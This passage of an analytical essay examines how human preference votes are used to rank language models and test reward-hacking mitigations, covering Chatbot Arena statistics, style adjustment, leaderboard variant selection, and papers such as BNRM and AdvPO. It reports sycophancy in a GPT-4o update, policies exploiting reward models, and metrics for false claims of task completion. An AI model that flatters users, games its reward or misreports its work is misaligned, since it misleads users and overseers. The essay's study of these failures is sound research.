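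Even so, two upsets among several thousand votes for a model shift its rating by less than a point, so the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, must have been almost exactly tied. A one-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.14%, which would take more than a million direct comparisons to detect with 90% power. The result is a good reason to put little weight on which model ranks first, but it does not mean the ratings were badly wrong, because removing two votes could not have moved a model from 20th place to first.

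Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also had only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings were harder to change when the ratings were further apart. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group then running the site tried to separate style from content. It added four measures to the Bradley-Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The model became

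$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths after the adjustment, $z_k$ is a difference in style and $\gamma_k$ is its effect on votes. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each measure to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good alternative would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was associated with the length of the answers that contained them.

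The adjustment moved some models a long way. Models could share a rank at the time, so several start in sixth place.

| Model | All prompts, unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both | Hard prompts, unadjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
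| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Grok-2-mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus before the adjustment and eight places below it afterwards. A handful of votes could not explain shifts this large.

Tone seems to matter too. In April 2025, the operators used a language model to classify the tone of answers, then added tone and emoji count to the regression. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the extra controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard from the company Scale that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

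None of these regressions can show whether style caused the votes. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make a model's answer both longer and more accurate. Adjusting for length would then remove some real quality, as happened in the experiments with GPT-4's detailed answers. The right adjustment may also depend on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena left style control off by default for the search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

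### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also use the votes to choose which model to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private variants on the site and published only the score of the version they released. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs.

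Choosing the top scorer among several model variants is best-of-n selection, with whole models in place of answers and human voters in place of the reward model. Suppose a developer tests ten variants with the same true rating of 1,200 and collects 1,000 votes on each. The standard error is about 11 points, and the highest of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring variant will therefore score about 1,217 on average, even though it is no better than the others.

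Real variants differ, so part of the winner's lead will last. In the next example, the standard deviations are 12 rating points for the quality of the variants' content, 16 for the appeal of their style, and 11 for sampling noise. If the three are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance.

| Variants tested | Winner's average lead over a typical variant | From noise | From style | From content |
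|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 35 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 46 | 11 | 22 | 13 |

New votes reduce only the part of the winner's lead that is due to noise. If the developer tests ten variants and the site adds 3,000 new votes to the winner's original 1,000, that part falls from 8 points to 2. The 17 points from style remain, because the new voters like the same style as the old ones.

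Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation is hard to use because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and another gives about 50 for twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and points out that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The standard-error formula gives 14 points for 50 identical variants, so LMArena's figure for the noise is reasonable.

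Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors that probably reflects some real difference in voters' preferences.

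LMArena argues that a lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means preferred by visitors to the site, but the model may not give more accurate or useful answers, since selection favors anything that wins votes.

Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they collect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data from the site and raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena noted that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure how much the model would have gained with human voters.

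Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues call the testing policy undisclosed and preferential, but LMArena says that it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as its systems can handle.

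Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models that were tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the noise in the scores, but the public still does not see how the losing variants scored.

### The Llama 4 variant

In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. The leaderboard version was an experimental variant that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", not the version those users had.

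Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected (Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public inspection, added the public version of Maverick to the site and promised to update their rules. Developers who want a score before the public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

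Meta's leaderboard score was for a model that readers could not use, a problem that more votes could not have corrected. Meta had also tuned this variant for the kind of judgment that the leaderboard measures. Its fall after the operators adjusted for tone and emojis suggests that some of its appeal came from style. Its answers were not necessarily worse, because the enthusiastic tone may have accompanied better content.

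The same distinction matters when researchers test a mitigation. They must have people rate the same policy they report on, run with the same instructions and settings, and they should say how many versions they tried before choosing it.

### The GPT-4o update

A few weeks later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

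OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. It gives no figures for the effect of each change.

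Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage. At least one of these measures closely resembled a reward the model had trained on, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had not gone wrong.

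Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process also had no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to good numbers from many users than to vague misgivings from a few experienced people, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. An earlier account,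 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Users' ratings were misleading, perhaps because users gave them before seeing how the advice turned out. A person who asks about a risky plan may give a thumbs-up to an encouraging answer and regret the plan a month later. Adding more users to the A/B test would have measured immediate reactions more precisely without revealing later regret.

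It is harder to say how far the case supports relying on expert testers. Their unease was a useful warning in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. A company that stopped every release over such doubts might reject many good ones. The testers' comments would have been most useful as a reason to run a specific test, such as giving the old and new models the same bad plans and having people check which model pointed out the risks.

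### Taste, prompts and manipulation

Votes from a public website don't come from a controlled experiment. Visitors choose when to come, what to ask and whether to vote. A model's rating may rise because its answers are better, but also because voters like its style, the prompts suit it, or some votes are dishonest.

The mix of prompts can change a model's rating even if the model and the voters' standards stay the same. Suppose a model wins 55% of casual conversations and 45% of coding tasks. If coding makes up 30% of votes, its overall win rate is 52%. If coding rises to 60%, the win rate falls to 49%. The mix may have shifted in a similar way in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. According to the changelog, these chats involve longer and harder prompts and more coding.

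The new votes also contained two biases that Arena had not seen before. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates and removes both effects in its regression. This worked because Arena knew each answer's position and maker. It cannot adjust in the same way for something it doesn't record, such as a voter's knowledge of the subject.

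Rigged votes are difficult to distinguish from honest preferences. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings, and another study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. That should catch people who vote at random, but a company's supporters could vote for its recognizable style and look much like people who honestly prefer it. A strict filter could also remove votes from honest people with unusual preferences.

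In its 2024 analysis, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which could separate the effect of style from the other explanations. For example, the site could take one model's answers, rewrite a random half of them in a more enthusiastic tone and check that the facts stayed the same. Any difference in win rate would then come from the tone, though the trial could not show whether users are right to like it.

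Arena has also started to measure what happens during longer tasks. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures capture some problems that a quick vote would miss, but they can also have flaws. Until September 2026, the score for responding to corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Models therefore had more chances to earn credit if they made more mistakes, and earned none if they got everything right the first time.

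## The human evaluations behind published mitigations

Researchers who propose a mitigation have far fewer human judgments than Arena does, and some use none. Ten papers illustrate this, eight of them from 2025 or 2026. Four are gold-model studies described earlier. In five others, people judged something, though not always the mitigation itself, and in the tenth GPT-4 did the judging. This selection favors papers that involved people, so it can't show how common human checks are.

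### Two experts and 50 pairs

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, proposed a new kind of reward model called BNRM. An ordinary reward model ends by multiplying each internal feature of an answer by a weight and adding up the results. BNRM does the same but allows no negative numbers:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\quad \Phi_k \ge 0$$

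Here $\theta_k$ measures how strongly an answer shows feature $k$, and $\Phi_k$ measures how much that feature counts in every answer. Training treats both as uncertain and pushes most of them toward zero, which should remove features that merely tend to accompany good answers. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for BNRM.

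Duan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO against a BNRM reward model. Two experts with PhD backgrounds compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 pairs from Arena-Hard, without knowing which model had written which answer. The published average is 51% wins, 18% ties and 31% losses. Each expert's percentages convert to these counts:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate among decisive judgments | Exact *p*-value |
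|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 55% | 0.56 |
| Expert 2 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 71% | 0.017 |
| Both | 51 | 18 | 31 | 62% | 0.035 |

The first expert's verdicts are consistent with the two models being equally good. The second expert's verdicts favor the trained model fairly clearly. The combined result is just statistically significant, but changing one win to a loss would raise the *p*-value to 0.06. The 95% interval for the combined win rate runs from about 51% to 72%, so the true gain could be large or almost nothing.

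Even this overstates the evidence, because the combined test treats the two experts' verdicts on the same pair as independent. Both experts probably named a winner on about 33 pairs. The totals do not show how often they chose the same one, but if they agreed 72% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did, the *p*-value rises to about 0.06.

The experts also used ties differently. They recorded almost the same number of wins, but the first called 6% of pairs ties and the second 30%. The second expert may have been more reluctant to name a loser. If ties had not been allowed, and her 15 had split as evenly as possible, she would have recorded 33 wins and 17 losses (*p* = 0.03) or 32 wins and 18 losses (*p* = 0.06).

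Two raters are also too few to support a claim about people in general. In a test that treats each expert's win rate as one observation, the lead would have to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be statistically significant, and it is only 1.7. The result may therefore hold for these two experts but not for other users.

The choice of comparison model limits the result more than the sample size does. The experts compared the trained model with its starting point, which tested whether training improved it. They did not compare it with a model trained in the same way against an ordinary reward model, which would have tested whether BNRM gave an advantage. They also did not compare checkpoints, which could have shown a decline during training. The hypothetical training run in the first section had a similar final win rate despite a long decline, so BNRM's 62% cannot rule out such a decline.

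Duan and colleagues compared BNRM with other reward methods on automatic benchmarks, but their reported averages don't match the individual scores in the same table. They report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6.6 points for a second model, whereas the individual scores give rises of 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the 7.5-point rise comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy went from 33% to 72%. BNRM still leads its best rival by about 6 points on the first model, but four of the five other methods have higher averages on the second.

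### A clear gain over a weak starting point

The human check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* produced a much clearer result. The method creates a list of criteria for each prompt before training. A language model scores each answer on these criteria and on overall quality, and short programs check requirements such as word counts. The paper presents this as a way to design rewards, not specifically as a remedy for overoptimization, but the method addresses the same weakness in learned reward models.

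The researchers recruited three non-experts internally to compare a 7-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training. They judged answers to 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks, two of them about writing. The researchers hid which model wrote each answer and randomized the order of the answers.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate among decisive judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
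| Rater 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 84% |
| Rater 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 83% |
| Rater 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 85% |
| Majority | 76 | 61 | 13 | 85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain an 85% win rate on the 89 pairs that were not ties, although the researchers call this only a diagnostic check. Splitting the ties evenly would still give the trained model 71% of all 150 pairs. The model's win rate was also very similar across the three raters, so the small number of raters matters much less than it did for BNRM. However, the raters were colleagues recruited from the same place and may share tastes that other users do not.

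Four AI judges also favored the trained model. By majority vote, it won 95 comparisons, tied 35 and lost 20, for a win rate of 83% excluding ties. Human judges declared more ties, but when they picked a winner, they chose the trained model about as often.

This is strong evidence of improvement. It is weaker evidence that the new reward is better than an ordinary one, because the same starting model also improved when the researchers trained it with Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model. That separate experiment used the same prompts and training budget.

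| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Prompt-level reward | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The new reward has a clear lead on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. On WritingBench, which GPT-4.1 scored, the ordinary reward model, Skywork, produced almost as large a gain as the new reward. WritingBench also supplied a third of the prompts in the human check. On those prompts, raters might well have preferred the Skywork-trained model to the starting model by a similar margin, and a direct comparison between the two trained models could have been close to a tie.

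### People as tie-breakers

One of the ten papers used people to help test for an advantage over ordinary training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced a method called AdvPO. It estimates how uncertain a reward model is about an answer from the model's final internal representation of it, $e(x,y)$:

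$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

The matrix $M$ summarizes the representations of the answers in the reward model's training data, and $b$ sets the width of the uncertainty range. An answer unlike the training data has a large $U$. During training, AdvPO searches this range for the reward function least favorable to the current policy, and improves the policy according to that function.

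The researchers first tested AdvPO with a gold reward model. Ordinary PPO's gold score rose and then fell while its proxy score kept climbing, but AdvPO avoided this drop. They then trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts to summarize.

GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If it chose the same winner both times, that result counted. If its choices differed or it declared a tie, three people voted and the majority decided. Swapping the order removes the effect of GPT-4's position bias, but not of any bias toward longer answers.

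AdvPO's final tally against ordinary PPO in dialogue was 62 wins, 98 ties and 40 losses. GPT-4's consistent verdicts always named a winner, so all 98 ties must have come from human votes. People therefore decided at least 98 of the 200 pairs, but the published win rate does not show how many of the 62 wins came from them. GPT-4 could have picked every winner, while people called every pair they judged a tie.

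On summaries, AdvPO beat PPO by a wide margin, 75 to 18 with 7 ties. But AdvPO had extra help, because its training compared each new answer with a reference answer, such as the one people had preferred in the original dataset. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of PPO that used reference answers without AdvPO's pessimism about uncertain rewards.

AdvPO's lead was much smaller against that fairer baseline. It won 71 dialogue pairs and lost 50 (*p* = 0.07), and won 55 summary pairs and lost 39 (*p* = 0.12). Combining the two gives a win rate of 59% (*p* = 0.014). AdvPO probably has some advantage beyond the reference answers, but its 81% win rate over ordinary PPO on summaries overstates that advantage.

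The choice of checkpoints may also have favored AdvPO. The researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on a validation set. If PPO was overoptimizing, that checkpoint could have come after quality had peaked. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. A stricter test would have applied the same uncertainty rule to PPO's checkpoints, to see whether stopping early could achieve the same gain.

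The instructions for the human voters also show how a study can build in a preference for length. For dialogue, voters were to treat more comprehensive answers with richer relevant arguments as better. For summaries, they were to prefer the more concise one if it captured the essential points. Both instructions are reasonable for their tasks, but a policy that writes more would win votes more easily in dialogue than in summarization.

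### Which results clear the noise floor

The next table compares these three papers' results, counting only decisive verdicts. The smallest detectable win rate assumes independent verdicts and 90% power. The last column shows how many times as long the winning method's answers would have to be for length alone to explain the result. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that people choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time when it is twice as long.

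| Method and opponent | Claim tested | Decisive verdicts | Win rate | Smallest detectable win rate | Length ratio that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNRM against starting model | Improvement | 82 | 62% | 68% | 1.8 |
| Prompt-level reward against starting model | Improvement | 89 | 85% | 67% | 7.7 |
| AdvPO against PPO, dialogue | Advantage | 102 | 61% | 66% | 1.7 |
| AdvPO against PPO, summaries | Advantage | 93 | 81% | 67% | 5.2 |
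| AdvPO against PPO with references, dialogue | Advantage | 121 | 59% | 65% | 1.5 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references, summaries | Advantage | 94 | 59% | 67% | 1.5 |

Only two of the six results exceed the smallest win rate their study could reliably detect. Length does not easily explain those two either, since optimization would have had to make the answers at least five times as long. Length could explain the other four if the winning answers were 50 to 80% longer, which is less than the growth Singhal and colleagues saw on WebGPT. These ratios are only illustrative, and they fit the summaries least well because the summary instructions asked for concision.

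A result below the detectable rate can still be real. BNRM's 62% and AdvPO's 61% in dialogue are nominally significant, though small studies that find a difference tend to overestimate it.

A preference for longer answers among raters can also make a mitigation look worse than it is. ODIN, a method from 2024, uses a reward model with two outputs to separate length from the other qualities people prefer. If a policy trained with ODIN writes shorter answers than an ordinary policy, a narrow loss in a comparison that doesn't adjust for length would be weak evidence that ODIN failed.

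### One author and 30 prompts

Some of the same problems arise with images. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that FlowDPO, which trains an image generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images, can push the generator toward images unlike anything it originally learned to make. Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term to the training objective that keeps the generator close to the preferred examples.

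Most of the evidence comes from automatic measures. On an artificial test problem, the best version of ThermoDPO scored 0.899, compared with 0.629 for FlowDPO. A simpler remedy, FlowDPO combined with further training on preferred examples, scored 0.857, so most of the gain did not require ThermoDPO. On a real image generator, ThermoDPO improved a measure of legible text by 47.5% and the average of four measures by 16%.

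The human check used 30 image prompts, and one of the paper's authors was the only rater. Even with no ties, a sample that small can reliably detect a difference only if the true win rate is about 78% or higher. With one rater, the check also can't show whether anyone else would see the same differences. An author knows each method's typical flaws and may recognize which method made an image even when the labels are hidden.

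When a reward model considers only one property, such as whether the text in an image is legible, a generator that exploits it often produces visibly damaged images. Han and colleagues themselves suggest that FlowDPO can also exploit reward models that score the whole image, but that the images still look fine and people don't notice the drift. If so, a human check would be best at catching failures that are already obvious.

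### Checking the judge instead of the mitigation

Researchers can also have people validate an automatic judge, then use the judge to evaluate the mitigation. This requires fewer human labels, but it only works if the judge is reliable for the comparison it is used to make.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, relied on GPT-4 for their main comparisons. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a representation $s$ that is meant to keep only the information that predicts human preference. A second component penalizes the policy when this representation is far from those of the starting model's answers:

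$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations. The distance is large when an answer is unusual for the starting model.

Miao and colleagues tracked each policy's win rate against the starting model throughout training. This tests for overoptimization better than a single comparison would because it shows directly whether performance declines, though GPT-4, rather than people, judged the responses. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate fell markedly in the later stages. With InfoRM, it held up on prompts that asked for help but declined somewhat on prompts that tested harmlessness, and the distance penalty reduced this decline.

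InfoRM defends using GPT-4 as the judge by citing earlier research in which GPT-4's judgments aligned well with human preferences. GPT-4 also detected at least one severe decline, which occurred with the ordinary reward model. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, however, a GPT-4 judge showed no decline in policies trained on its own labels, which is a reason for caution. InfoRM learned from human labels, so the risk that GPT-4 missed a decline is smaller, but its policies could still exploit any preferences that GPT-4 shares with the people who supplied those labels.

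Miao and colleagues also measured reward hacking by counting the answers whose distance $D(s)$ was improbably large. This count is a useful warning sign for policies trained in other ways, but it is weaker evidence for a policy trained with a penalty that keeps $D(s)$ small, because the penalty lowers the count whether or not it improves the answers.

As a further check, they asked GPT-4 to label individual answers as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. A related paper, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), compared such labels with human annotators' judgments. The annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 97.5% of the time in general dialogue. For summaries, where simple instructions to GPT-4 did not work well, the annotators agreed with labels from an InfoRM-based detector 95% of the time.

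Those rates are much higher than the usual agreement about preferences, probably because it is easier to see that a summary copies the original post than to decide which of two fluent summaries is better. The rates also depend on how common hacking was in the sample. If 5% of answers were hacked, a detector that never reported hacking would agree with people 95% of the time.

The human annotators and the automatic labelers were looking for the same known problems. If a policy stopped repeating itself but started making convincing factual errors, both would record less hacking. Their high agreement supports using these labels to count familiar failures, but it does not show that people preferred the mitigated policy's answers, or that quality held up in ways the list of problems didn't cover.

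A direct human check of the larger gains in Miao and colleagues' paper would have required few comparisons. On one set of dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred a policy trained with InfoRM to one trained with an ordinary reward model in 58.5% of comparisons, with 27.6% ties and 13.9% losses. If human raters had the same preferences, about 40 pairs would be enough to detect the difference with 90% power. The distance penalty's own contribution would be harder to confirm. On AlpacaFarm prompts, the version with the penalty won 28.6% of comparisons with the version without it and lost 27.6%, a difference that would take almost 60,000 pairs to detect.

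### How much the other evidence adds

The remaining comparisons show where the rest of the evidence for these mitigations comes from. The titles of two papers are shortened.

| Paper | Comparison | Judge | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Ordinary reward model, and successive checkpoints | GPT-4 | Advantage and no decline |
| Han and colleagues | FlowDPO | Automatic scores, plus one author on 30 prompts | Advantage |
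| *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* | Automatic hacking labels against human ones | People | None of the three |
| Coste and colleagues | Single reward model | Gold reward model | Advantage |
| *Behavior-Supported Regularization* | Starting model | Gold reward model and a language model | Improvement |
| *Importance Sampling* | Increasing KL distance | Gold reward model | No decline |
| Ono and colleagues | Other training methods | Gold reward model and GPT-4.1 Nano | Advantage |

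None of the ten papers reports human win rates for a mitigated policy at successive points in training. The evidence for the most important claim, that quality did not decline while the proxy reward kept rising, comes from gold reward models and GPT-4.

Researchers can fairly reply that they never meant the human check to stand alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* describes its human judgments as auxiliary evidence, so it would be unreasonable to expect its 150 pairs to serve as a full evaluation. Duan and colleagues likewise present their two experts' judgments alongside GPT-4.1's verdicts on Arena-Hard, results on several benchmarks, and a gold-model test of best-of-n. A small human check can reveal a gross failure that all the automatic measures missed, such as a policy that has started writing nonsense.

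The reply is strongest when it draws on different kinds of evidence about the same claim, with different weaknesses. In the BNRM paper, GPT-4.1 and the two experts both compared the trained model with its starting point. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in 69% of decisive verdicts and the experts in 62%, a difference well within the sampling error. Their agreement is stronger evidence of an improvement than either result alone, though GPT-4.1 and the experts may both favor longer answers.

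Combining several kinds of evidence makes a weaker case when each kind supports a different claim. To evaluate BNRM, Duan and colleagues used human experts to test for improvement over the starting model, benchmarks to test for an advantage over alternatives, and a gold model to test for a decline. The human result cannot correct a mistake in the other two. For instance, the final policy could still beat its starting model in the experts' comparison even if the gold model missed a decline. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding from the consistent gains that mitigating reward hacking produced "genuine improvements in response quality". The experts' verdicts suggest that the trained model's answers were better, but they do not show that reduced reward hacking was the reason.

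Testing that explanation would require people to compare the BNRM policy with one trained against an ordinary reward model. The difference would probably be smaller than either policy's lead over the starting model. If the BNRM policy wins 69% of decisive comparisons with the starting model, as it did with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the ordinary policy wins 64%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the BNRM policy would win about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. Detecting that preference with 90% power would take about 840 decisive judgments, or roughly 1,000 pairs if 18% are ties.

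At AlpacaFarm's price of $0.30 a judgment, crowdworkers could do this for about $310. Experts would need almost 70 hours if they spent four minutes on each pair, as the graduate students in the Arena check did. Most research groups can afford crowdworkers, but crowdworkers are the raters most likely to miss factual errors. As a compromise, crowdworkers could judge all 1,000 pairs and experts could rejudge a random 100. This would take the experts under seven hours and show whether the crowd's errors favored one of the two policies by a large margin.
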